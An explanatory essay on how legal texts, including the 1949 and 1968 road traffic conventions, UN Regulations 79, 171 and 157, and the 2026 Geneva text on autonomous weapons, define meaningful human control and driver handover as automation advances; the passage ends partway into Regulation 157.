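# How legal texts define meaningful human control, and whether the definitions hold as automation improves

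## What a legal rule about human control has to specify

Meaningful human control is the demand that a person's control over a machine be real and not only formal. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into use in 2013, during the debate on autonomous weapons, and lawyers have since applied it to cars, medicine and software that helps make decisions about people. No treaty in force defines it, but several legal texts deal with a person's control over a machine, and they describe that person in quite different ways: the international conventions on road traffic, the United Nations regulations for vehicles, a US Department of Defense directive on weapons, a text on autonomous weapons that government experts agreed in Geneva in September 2026, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk.

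A legal rule can name a controller without giving that person any power. A legislature can declare that whoever sits in the driver's seat controls the car, but whether that person could have prevented a particular crash depends on how fast the car was going, what the dashboard showed, and how long the person had been sitting there with nothing to do. A nominal controller is a person whom a legal text treats as in control, whether or not that person can affect the outcome. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory report that delegates at the Geneva talks have taken up "nominal human control" as a problem in its own right. They link it to the "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision.

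In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a human operator on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The system did not brake in time and the operator did not step in. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) points out that the court case ended with only the operator liable, although the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause. The paper adds that the Arizona regulator arguably bears some responsibility too. The operator had a working brake pedal and had been looking at a phone, so this is not a pure case of a powerless controller. But the arrangement relied on one person staying alert for long stretches while the car mostly needed no help.

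Lawyers treat control as a reason to give a person duties beforehand and to hold that person answerable afterwards. Normally a court establishes by an independent test that a person had control before it attaches legal consequences. Abbink and colleagues conclude that the law cannot simply declare someone to be in control in order to have someone to blame.

That claim is too strong as a description of what legislatures do. Some legal texts contain deeming clauses, which treat a requirement as met when some other condition holds, and the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic now has one about the driver. The law also openly holds people liable for things they did not control. In many countries, for example, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence. The argument is stronger against rules that blame people on the basis of control they never had.

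### Five questions

A rule about human control has to specify who exercises control, what that person must be able to do, when they must be able to do it, what they control, and what follows if nobody exercises control. If the rule leaves one of these open, whatever happens once the machine is running will settle it.

The person nearest the machine is only the most obvious candidate for controller. The manufacturer decides how the brakes respond, an employer decides how many screens one person watches, and a commander decides where a weapon goes. Abbink and colleagues list the number of people involved as one reason humans lose control, along with the speed of machines and the opacity of systems built on deep neural networks. Naming several controllers may not solve this problem, since each can assume that another is watching.

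On what the controller must be able to do, the most usable account comes from a NATO research team, and Boardman and McNeish set it out. It has six parts:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does, either live or through limits set earlier
- enough time to decide and act
- an accurate enough picture of the situation
- enough understanding of the system's state to judge its information and recommendations
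- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances

Three of the six requirements on the list concern what the person knows. A stop button meets only one of the six, the ability to change what the system does. The NATO team also treats all six as matters of degree. This is awkward for lawyers because a court usually has to decide whether or not the driver was in control, so somebody has to set a threshold for each requirement.

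A person can exercise control before the machine starts, while it runs, or afterwards, by reviewing what it did and changing the settings for next time. A statute can grant a power to intervene while the machine runs without specifying whether that means within two seconds or within ten minutes.

A rule also has to specify what the person controls. Control over a car could mean control over its speed and path at every moment, or over the decision to let it drive itself on a particular road at a particular time. With weapons, it can even be unclear which components make up the system. The Geneva text characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international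 lawyer Aurel Sari considers a network of sensors, computers and weapons. The sensor that finds the target and the weapon that strikes it may differ from one engagement to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the system. An officer with control over "the system" would then control a set of components that could change between engagements.

Finally, the rule has to specify a default, which is what happens when a person has to respond and does not, because of inattention or a dead radio link. For a self-driving car, the rule may provide for a transition demand, which is the system's request that a human take over driving. If nobody does, the rule may then provide for a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is what the vehicle does to reach a safe state, such as slowing to a halt. For weapons, the default can decide whether anyone dies. If the officer does not respond,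 an attack that needs approval does not happen, but an attack that the officer can only veto goes ahead. A rule may also punish the person who did not respond, which settles who is held responsible but does not change what the machine does.

### The forms a control rule can take

Most control rules use one of five forms, or a mixture of them.

| Form of rule | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
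| Direct operation | Works the machine from moment to moment | A driver must at all times be able to control the vehicle. |
| Approval of each act | Agrees before the machine acts | An officer must confirm every target before a missile launches. |
| Power to override | Replaces or cancels what the system is doing | A recruiter can discard the ranking that software gives to job applicants. |
| Operating limits set in advance | Fixes where, when, for how long and against what the system may act | A commander releases a drone for one hour, over one stretch of sea, against warships only. |
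| Assigned responsibility | Answers for the result | A company that runs driverless taxis pays their traffic fines. |

Assigned responsibility differs from the others because the responsible party may have no direct contact with the machine. It can still change what the machine does if the party who pays can also redesign the machine or take it off the road. Fining a passenger would not have this effect, because a passenger can do neither.

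Under operating limits, a person doesn't have to act quickly but does have to anticipate what will happen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example of how foresight can fail in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on a July draft of the Geneva text. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time an autonomous weapon reaches it. The ICRC therefore proposed a clause confining these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships, whose military character doesn't change in this way.

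More human control is not always better, because a person who can override a machine can also cancel something it was doing correctly. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating control and give the example of drunk driving, which would not be a problem for a car that drives itself.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and diplomats often classify systems by a person's place in the control loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person before it acts. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

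Boardman and McNeish accept that the picture is clear but warn that it may oversimplify. In an invented example, software proposes a target every 20 seconds, and an officer needs two minutes to check each one properly. The officer is in the loop for every strike but can properly check only one proposal in six, so the rest are approved on trust or pile up. The commander who released a drone for one hour over one stretch of sea is out of the loop for that hour if the drone has no radio link, but has probably had more say over who might die than the officer. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes similarly argued in a 2016 briefing paper, quoted by Abbink and colleagues, that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicated it, without awareness of what is going on, does not have control in any substantive sense.

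A person on the loop may be no better able to exercise control. An enemy can jam the communications link. A system that defends a small area against incoming missiles may have to react faster than any human can. One supervisor may have too many machines to watch or too much information to take in. Boardman and McNeish argue that in such cases control may only be feasible beforehand, and that whoever exercises it has to think through the ethical and legal contingencies before they arise.

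### Driving levels and type approval

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a comparable set of labels for cars, a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. At level 1 the car either steers or manages its speed, and at level 2 it does both. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, which means the driver must keep watching and stays responsible. From level 3 upwards the car has an automated driving system, hardware and software that carry out the whole driving task on a sustained basis. At level 3 a person must still be ready to answer a transition demand. A level 4 system can reach a safe state without human help, but it drives only under certain conditions, such as on particular streets or in fair weather. Level 5 has no such restriction.

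These levels are engineering terms, and they do not measure how much influence anyone has over a car. A level 2 car is still level 2 even if it steers so well for so long that its driver stops watching.

Type approval is official certification, before sale, that a vehicle type meets technical regulations. An authority checks the type once, and the manufacturer can then sell any number of cars that conform to it. Countries that apply the same UN regulation accept one another's approvals. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles. Type approval matters for control because it sets requirements for the car, such as how it must warn its driver and how long it must wait for a response. The driver's duties come from traffic law, so a car could pass every test and still leave its driver with a duty that few people can perform.

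### Duties in attack, and automation bias

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), sets three duties for anyone who attacks. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

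The duty to cancel an attack assumes that someone can still learn of a change and act on it. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but it usually lands within a minute or two. A drone that circles in search of a target may fly for hours, during which the facts on the ground can change.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even against other evidence. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app's instruction to turn despite a sign forbidding it. The bias can also lead people not to check for a problem because no alarm has gone off. Experiments have found it in professionals as well as novices. Rules that rely on a person to approve or override a machine's decisions are the most vulnerable to this bias, because they depend on that person disagreeing with the machine when it is wrong.

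### Which of the texts bind

The road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 are treaties. They bind the countries that joined them and govern drivers through national traffic law. The UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them under a 1958 agreement and govern manufacturers through type approval. The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without a national statute, though its duties take effect in stages.

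The US directive, number 3000.09, is an internal Department of Defense order. Commanders and officials must follow it, but the department's leadership can rewrite it without asking Congress, and other states have no claim under it.

The Geneva text is not yet law and may never become law. A group of experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries, adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. In 2023 those countries had asked the group for "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). That wording left open whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something weaker. Before the final sessions, Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the text under discussion as non-binding.

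In November the member countries met to decide what to do with it. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. In the meantime, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon.

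## The driver in the road traffic conventions, 1949 to today

Two treaties set the basic rules for driving in most of the world: the Convention on Road Traffic signed in Geneva in 1949, and a longer convention of the same name signed in Vienna in 1968. Countries that join them also admit one another's vehicles and drivers. Bryant Walker Smith (2020), in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, counted 133 member states, of which 52 had joined only the 1949 convention, 34 only the 1968 one, and 47 both. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, usually called WP.1, looks after both treaties. It is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), though Brazil, India, Japan and Australia also send delegates.

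### What a driver has to be able to do

Article 8 of the 1949 convention requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". Article 8 of the 1968 convention repeats both rules almost word for word, but requires a driver only for moving vehicles.

Vellinga (2019), in *Automated driving and its challenges to international traffic law*, points out that a driver might meet the requirement to be able to control the car without exercising any control, provided they could do so at any time. Someone using cruise control with a foot near the brake would meet it, but an empty seat would not, because somebody has to have the ability.

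Article 13 of the 1968 convention is stricter. A driver must "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control" and be ready to perform any manoeuvre the situation requires. The driver must also drive slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road and before any foreseeable obstruction. Merely being able to control the vehicle is hardly enough to meet these duties, since somebody has to watch the road and adjust the speed to it. Article 10 of the 1949 convention contains a more limited version, mostly about speed.

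A 2006 amendment to the 1968 convention discourages drivers from doing anything other than driving, but the strength of the wording varies by language. Smith notes that drivers "shall" minimise other activities in the English text, "must avoid" them in the French and "should avoid" them in the Russian. WP.1 later identified circumstances in which drivers may do other things.

Neither convention does much to clarify who the driver is. The 1968 convention defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road. Vellinga found that a French delegate complained in 1949 that defining "driver" this way was not defining it at all, so the French version of the 1949 convention adds people who have effective control.

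Courts in the Netherlands and Germany, which both belong to the 1968 convention, have filled the gap in different ways. Dutch courts treat anyone who influences a vehicle's direction or speed by operating its controls as its driver. A passenger who pulls the handbrake is the driver for that moment, and so is someone who walks beside a car with its engine running and steers through the open window. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that someone who has pulled over usually remains the driver until the engine is off.

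### Who drives a driverless taxi?

Suppose a passenger gets into the back of a driverless taxi. The passenger can change the destination or press a button that makes the car pull over, but cannot steer. Smith describes three readings that governments have put forward at WP.1, and each treats this taxi differently:

- Only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver. The taxi has none, so it breaches the conventions.
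- A human with strategic control, such as choosing the destination or telling the car to stop, is a driver. The passenger qualifies.
- The conventions did not contemplate automated driving, so their rules about drivers do not apply to it.

Smith adds in a footnote that the driver could also be the automated driving system itself, or the company that developed it.

The idea that the passenger is the driver is hard to reconcile with the rest of the 1968 convention, which requires a driver to hold a permit and be physically and mentally fit to drive. If the passenger is the driver, the taxi cannot lawfully take a drunk adult or a twelve-year-old home. Vellinga objects that the driver in these treaties makes decisions that take effect at once, such as swerving or braking, while the passenger only says where to go. On her account, a passenger who pulled an emergency brake might be the driver for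 that moment, as in the Dutch handbrake case.

Treating the software as the driver has some official support in the United States. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle regulator, told Google that if no human occupant could drive the car, "driver" in several federal safety standards should mean whatever was doing the driving. Vellinga replies that a technical standard uses the word only as a reference point, for example to specify whom a warning light must alert, whereas the conventions give the driver duties. Software is not a person, and although a company is a person in law, it can't hold a driving permit or be physically fit. Smith is more open to treating the company as the driver, because he expects developers to keep supervising their systems, updating the software and maintaining the data, which comes close to operating the cars.

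Article 8's treatment of animals slightly supports the looser readings. A shepherd counts as a driver under both conventions, although sheep walk and avoid most obstacles without instruction. But the drafters used "guide" for animals and "control" for vehicles, so they apparently expected more of the driver of a vehicle.

Vellinga seems right that, on the wording alone, a fully automated vehicle has no driver. The reading that the conventions don't apply is hard to reconcile with the word "every", and the other readings define "driver" so broadly that the attached duties no longer make sense. But a treaty's meaning also depends on its members' practice. Smith observes that if automated driving becomes prevalent, that could itself become a strong argument that it is lawful. He also notes that civil law countries that copied the 1968 rules into their own statutes tend towards the strict reading,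 while common law countries in the 1949 convention tend towards the flexible ones, with exceptions on both sides.

### From "able to control" to "can switch off"

Driver assistance raised the problem before driverless cars did. A lane-keeping system turns the steering wheel by itself, and by 2013 lawyers and engineers were arguing about whether the driver was still "at all times" able to control the car. That year the international carmakers' association, OICA, submitted a proposal, *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). Germany had submitted a similar one. Belgium, France, Italy, Sweden and the United States submitted another paper, although the United States had not joined the 1968 convention. WP.29, the UN forum that writes technical regulations for vehicles, asked Germany and OICA to send WP.1 a joint text.

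The amendment that came into force on 23 March 2016 added paragraph 5bis to Article 8. The paragraph covers "vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven". It deems a system to conform with the control duties in Articles 8 and 13 if the system's construction, fitting and use meet international technical regulations for vehicles. A system that does not meet them is still deemed to conform if it "can be overridden or switched off by the driver".

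The convention therefore requires an override or off switch only when a system doesn't follow the technical regulations, though the regulations themselves may require one. This is sensible, because a speed limiter on a lorry is useful only if the driver can't override it, and few people would want drivers to disable anti-lock brakes in the middle of a skid. But it also means that the engineers and officials who write equipment rules at WP.29 largely decide what counts as control for drivers under the treaty.

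The fallback replaces a test of the driver's ability to control the vehicle at every moment with a test of whether the system has an off switch. An inspector can easily check for a switch but can't check a driver's ability in a factory. However, the switch test gives the same result whether the driver is alert or asleep. Switching the system off also doesn't steer the car. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 33 metres every second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel travels 100 metres first, even if the switch works perfectly.

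Paragraph 5bis treats the system as conforming with the control duties, but it does not treat every person who uses the system as being in control. A driver who falls asleep while using a lawful lane-keeping system can still breach Article 8 or Article 13, and the car still needs a driver under the first paragraph of Article 8. These duties protect other road users only to the extent that drivers can stay awake and attentive, and they leave the driver with the blame if the system makes that harder.

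### What Article 34bis treats as a driver

Paragraph 5bis did not cover a car that nobody was driving. Eight governments, including France, Sweden, Switzerland and Russia, proposed a separate article for that case in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). WP.1 adopted it without changes that September, with Germany abstaining, according to UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020).

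The new Article 34bis rests on two definitions. An automated driving system is a vehicle system that uses hardware and software "to exercise dynamic control of a vehicle on a sustained basis". Dynamic control means carrying out "all the real-time operational and tactical functions required to move the vehicle". The definition lists steering and speed, monitoring the road, responding to events in traffic, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. It does not list choosing the destination, so a system can still count as an automated driving system if a human does that.

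Because the definition includes the word "all", a system that steers and brakes but relies on a human to watch the road does not exercise dynamic control, and Article 34bis does not apply, however well the system steers. The sponsors also changed one word in the French definition, from "uninterrupted" to "prolonged". A requirement of uninterrupted control might have excluded a system that drives along a motorway for an hour and then issues a transition demand.

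Under the operative sentence, the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated ..." that meets certain conditions. The system must comply with domestic technical regulations and any applicable international ones, and with "domestic legislation governing operation". A final sentence limits the effect to the territory of the country where those rules apply. Because of the word "while", the car needs a human driver again once the system returns control, with all the duties in Articles 8 and 13.

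| | Article 8, paragraph 5bis | Article 34bis |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 23 March 2016 | 14 July 2022 |
| Covers | Systems that influence how a person drives | Systems that do all the real-time driving |
| Treats as met | The duty to be able to control the vehicle | The requirement that the vehicle have a driver |
| Condition | International technical regulations, or an override or off switch | Technical regulations, plus national law on operation |
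| Territorial limit | None | Only where the relevant national rules apply |

Paragraph 5bis and Article 34bis are not interchangeable. The explanatory memorandum attached to the proposal expressly excludes the systems covered by paragraph 5bis from Article 34bis, so a manufacturer can't rely on that article to treat a driver assistance system as the driver.

The amendment could take effect without governments voting for it, because silence counts as consent under the 1968 convention. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1*, the UN circulated the text in January 2021, and members then had twelve months to reject it or call for a conference. Unless a third of them did so, the amendment would come into force six months after that deadline. Smith counted 81 members, so 27 objections would have stopped it.

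### Does the article keep the word and remove the human?

A critic could say that Article 34bis keeps the driver requirement in name only. The convention still requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but a vehicle with nobody in it now meets that requirement. The article treats the requirement as met without making the software, the manufacturer or a person in a control room the driver.

This describes the text accurately, and the empty position causes a practical difficulty. Vellinga counted more than 140 uses of the word "driver" in the 56 articles of the 1968 convention. Drivers must overtake on the correct side, take extra care around vulnerable road users and avoid braking abruptly without a safety reason. Article 34bis deals with the requirement to have a driver, but it doesn't transfer the driver's other duties to anyone. It also doesn't settle whether a person who sits behind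 the wheel while the system drives is still a driver with a duty to limit other activities. WP.1 was discussing that question at the same 2020 session and had not yet agreed which kinds of vehicle it covered.

WP.1 had other models to choose from. Vellinga points to shipping and aviation, which have long used autopilots. The international collision rules for ships require the vessel, rather than a named person, to alter course, and add that its owner, master and crew remain answerable for neglect. Under the rules of the air, the pilot-in-command is responsible for the flight "whether manipulating the controls or not". A road convention based on these models would apply its traffic rules to the vehicle and make a designated person or company responsible for compliance. The 1968 convention already has one such provision, on vehicles overtaking near pedestrian crossings. Vellinga prefers to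 build on a Dutch doctrine that lets a court treat someone as the offender even though another person physically committed the act.

Rewriting the whole convention would have taken years, and governments disagreed about whether it needed any change. Smith explains the word "deemed" as deliberately ambiguous. It allowed governments that thought the convention prohibited driverless cars to say the amendment had changed the rule, while those that thought such cars were already lawful could say it had confirmed the rule. Some of the first group had hinted at drastic steps, including leaving the convention and rejoining with a reservation, if WP.1 did not decide in time. Smith thinks the ambiguity helped WP.1 stop arguing about whether automated vehicles were legal and turn to the conditions for operating them safely.

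The sponsors' memorandum also cites safety, noting that WP.1 had recognised the potential of automated driving systems to make roads safer. That potential is weak evidence that they will, and Article 34bis sets no standard of its own. Nor does it refer to WP.1's 2018 resolution, which recommended that automated systems obey traffic rules and react to unforeseen situations in a way that minimises danger. A system that meets the national rule satisfies the treaty's driver requirement, however lax that rule is.

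A better safety argument is that if WP.1 had insisted on a human driver in every automated car, that person would probably have been a driver in name only, perhaps the passenger with the stop button. An article that openly drops the human driver at least avoids implying that such a person is in control. It becomes objectionable if national law then fails to assign the driver's role to anyone else.

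That task falls to each country. The Department for Transport describes the amendment as a way for countries to ensure that a driver's usual duties "are still fulfilled", in a form that suits their own law. The sponsors' memorandum adds that no country has to accept automated driving systems just because another country allows them. This protects a government that distrusts a neighbour's testing, but it undercuts the convention's purpose of making the rules the same across borders. A self-driving lorry may meet the driver requirement in one country and breach it on entering the next.

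### Countries in the 1949 convention

Article 34bis amended only the 1968 convention. The United States, Canada and Japan belong only to the 1949 convention, which still requires a driver for every vehicle and contains neither deeming clause. Amending it would take the express acceptance of two-thirds of its members, or 66 of the 99 that Smith counted. Governments have proposed amendments but never adopted one.

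This has not kept driverless taxis off American streets. The United States can rely on a flexible reading of the 1949 text, and Smith himself argued in a 2014 article that the treaty probably does not prohibit automated driving, because a human who can intervene is likely to satisfy it. That argument works well when a person is at the wheel, but for an empty car it needs further support, such as a remote operator or one of the broader readings of the treaty.

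The amendment could have made these readings harder to defend. If the 1968 convention had to change before driverless cars were lawful, the nearly identical words in the 1949 convention presumably still prohibit them. A country in both treaties could end up arguing that the same car has a driver under one but not the other. The drafters chose "deemed" partly to avoid this, since a clause that may only confirm existing law doesn't imply that the 1949 convention prohibits driverless cars.

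The United Kingdom, which belongs to both conventions, took advantage of the ambiguity. The Department for Transport called the amendment "merely clarificatory" and maintained that both conventions had always been flexible enough. It took the same view for the Crown Dependencies and Overseas Territories, where it says only the 1949 convention applies. The position is consistent, but it depends on other governments not contesting it. Some delegates at WP.1 have argued that the 1949 convention no longer binds countries that joined the 1968 one. Others reply that those countries still have obligations under the 1949 convention to countries that joined only that one.

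### The search for a new instrument

A separate treaty on automated vehicles could cover members of both conventions and settle who takes over the driver's duties. In September 2020, WP.1 approved terms of reference for a group of experts to draft a new legal instrument, after its parent body, the Inland Transport Committee, had declined to approve an earlier version. At the same WP.1 session, Canada and the United States said that no new convention was needed.

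UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) set the group a tight schedule, with an assessment of the road safety challenges due by May 2022, a recommendation on the type of instrument by that December, and a first set of legal provisions by May 2023. A footnote allowed all these dates to slip, and they slipped. By the end of 2024, according to UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-seventh Session* (2024), WP.1 was asking for the group to continue until June 2027. WP.1 was also discussing remote driving and working on a framework of key principles for automated vehicle safety and "human centred needs".

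According to UNECE's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the eighty-eighth session* (2026), WP.1 has since set up a different group to work on part of the subject, an informal working group on the safe use of automated driving systems in traffic. Its co-chairs come from Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Two of those three countries are outside the 1968 convention, so the group includes countries on both sides of that divide. But an informal group is not a treaty conference, and American involvement doesn't show that the United States now wants a convention.

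Technical regulation has moved faster. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that WP.29 approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Where a country applies them, they can count among the international technical rules that a system must meet under Article 34bis. The article's other condition is compliance with national law on operation, which still has no binding international counterpart. WP.1 scheduled its autumn session for 5 to 9 October 2026 and had explored a special session alongside WP.29 in Santiago de Chile in November, but no new treaty on the use of automated vehicles is in force.

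## Assisted driving and the ten-second handover: UN Regulations 79, 171 and 157

Three of the technical regulations that paragraph 5bis relies on matter most for cars with a person at the wheel. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment. Regulation 171 covers systems that control both steering and speed while the driver supervises. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself along a motorway and the driver must be ready to take over.

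### The force needed to override the steering

Regulation 79 began as a rule about mechanical parts, and its drafters assumed that a strong enough steering column would not fail. Once manufacturers wanted electronics to influence the steering, the drafters also had to address who was steering. Böning and Canny (2021) explain in *Easing the Brakes on Autonomous Driving* that the regulation distinguishes systems that leave the driver in primary control from systems that need no driver. They add that, until recently, lawyers commonly agreed that the regulation kept autonomous cars off the road.

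The regulation requires that the driver be able to override assisted steering at any time by a deliberate action. For lane keeping, it also limits the force needed to 50 newtons at the steering wheel, about the weight of five kilograms. An inspector can measure this force with a gauge, but this test, like the off-switch test in paragraph 5bis, doesn't measure the driver's attention.

The drafters dealt with attention separately, by checking whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. A version of Regulation 79 that took effect on 10 October 2017, and that Australia adopted in the Department of Infrastructure, Regional Development and Cities' *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018), introduced timed warnings for lane-keeping systems. A driver who let go of the wheel got a visual warning within 15 seconds and an audible one within 30. If the driver still didn't take the wheel, the system switched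 itself off no more than 30 seconds after the audible warning. This default is strange because the driver might have been asleep when the car stopped steering, up to a minute after they let go and, at 130 km/h, up to 2.2 kilometres down the road.

### Hands, eyes and a clock

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect on 22 September 2024 and covers "driver control assistance systems", which are level 2 systems on the SAE scale. According to *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out*, published by ERTICO, a European partnership on transport technology, the regulation extends such assistance to other types of road. Regulation 79 had allowed assisted lane changes only on motorways.

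On paper, Regulation 171 keeps the driver in control. Its definition of dynamic control states that "only a driver is in charge and responsible" and that the system merely assists. According to the introduction, a system may not manage to follow every country's traffic rules during a manoeuvre, and the regulation deems the driver's continued involvement to compensate for this. A driver who crosses a border is therefore supposed to catch an illegal lane change that the software proposes.

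To keep the driver involved, the car has to monitor both hands and eyes. It counts the driver as disengaged if the hands leave the wheel, or if the gaze leaves every area that matters for driving. In the original text, a look at the dashboard counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, a series of deadlines then applies. Adding up the intervals gives the latest moment at which each step may come, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go:

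| What the car must do | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s (10 s if the eyes are on the road) |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s (20 s) |
| Alert to take over without assistance | 13 s | No separate deadline |
| Start of an automatic stop | 18 s | 25 s (30 s) |

A manufacturer may use shorter intervals or skip stages. If the driver never responds, the car must stop safely, and some systems must be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane first. If this happens more than once on a trip, the assistance must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

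These deadlines are reasonable for a driver who has fallen ill or dozed off, but long for one who is reading a message. In five seconds a car covers 69 metres at 50 km/h and 181 metres at 130 km/h. In 18 seconds at the higher speed, it covers 650 metres. The level 2 system keeps steering and braking during that time, but it can't deal with everything on the road.

The driver can also restart the timer with a brief glance back at the road. The glance must be long enough for the situation, but the only fixed minimum is 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers must therefore have a strategy of their choice for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, such as an immediate warning.

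The override rules are more exact. The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time. If the driver brakes harder than the system, its speed control switches off until the driver reactivates it. After the driver presses the accelerator, the system resumes speed control by itself. The 50-newton limit for steering also applies here. The manufacturer must design the system so that its actions and failures remain controllable for a driver with a realistic reaction time. This improves on requiring only an off switch, because the approval authority has to consider the time a driver needs as well as the force. But the realistic reaction time is that of an attentive driver, and the drafters write in the introduction that drivers are likely to supervise a better system less.

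### When the car no longer asks first

The original Regulation 171 had several blank paragraphs marked "reserved", including ones for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. The first major amendment, called the 01 series, filled that gap by allowing a system to start manoeuvres and skip requests to hold the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A United Nations notice (2025) records that no country applying the regulation objected within six months, so the amendment became binding on 26 September 2025.

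The change from confirmation to initiation matters because it reverses what happens when the driver does nothing. Under the original text, a driver could order a lane change with the indicator, or the car could propose one and wait. If the driver did nothing, the car stayed in its lane. With a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car changes lane unless the driver stops it, even if the driver is not paying attention. The 2024 text already envisaged that the car would announce such a manoeuvre at least three seconds ahead "where possible". At 130 km/h, the car travels 108 metres in those three seconds, while the driver has to notice the message, look in the mirror and decide whether the car has missed something.

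The next amendment, the 02 series, would go further by allowing system-initiated manoeuvres off the motorway, and also when the car isn't asking for hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, describes the combination as hands off on motorways and hands on everywhere else, including in towns. The proposal also tightens driver monitoring. WP.29 was due to vote on it in June 2026, and because of the six-month objection period it could not bind any country before the end of December 2026.

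A smaller draft, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarised in May, would extend hands-off driving under the 01 series to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. Such roads need at least two lanes, a barrier between the two directions, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, and no level crossings or junctions. The car would have to prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel at least seven seconds before the highway-like stretch ended, which is about 253 metres at 130 km/h. The draft was due for a vote in November 2026.

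Some delegates to GRVA, the WP.29 working party that prepares these texts, disliked the pace of change. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* includes excerpts from the January 2026 session, at which China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough to add to. Norway's representative asked much the same, and worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres brought assistance too close to automated driving. The head of the drafting group replied that each amendment added new uses and wasn't meant to repair a safety deficiency. That didn't address the request for evidence. If an amendment gives the car more to do, a regulator would want evidence about how drivers supervised the previous version. The chair of GRVA eventually invited all delegations to send safety data.

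ETSC complains that Europe is "driving blind" because it has no central agency that collects and investigates such crashes, whereas US manufacturers must report them to the federal regulator. This is a little too strong, since Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, and its 02 series requires them to report crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag to approval authorities. But an approval authority that has certified a car is not an independent investigator, so ETSC's request for one seems fair.

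China had practical reasons to ask. 刘 (2026), in *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标*, reported for the newspaper National Business Daily that 69% of new passenger cars sold in China in January and February 2026 had level 2 assistance, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. In February 2026 the same newspaper reported that a man who got drunk, switched on the assistance and went to sleep in the passenger seat was held criminally liable. The Supreme People's Court made clear that a driver who activates such a system remains responsible for safety. Few people would object to that outcome, but cases are harder when the driver was sober, in the driver's seat and more or less watching the road.

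### Regulation 157, from activation to standstill

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the activated system is "in primary control of the vehicle" and must perform the whole driving task, including handling failures. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited use to traffic jams. Since 4 January 2023 the cap has been 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop.

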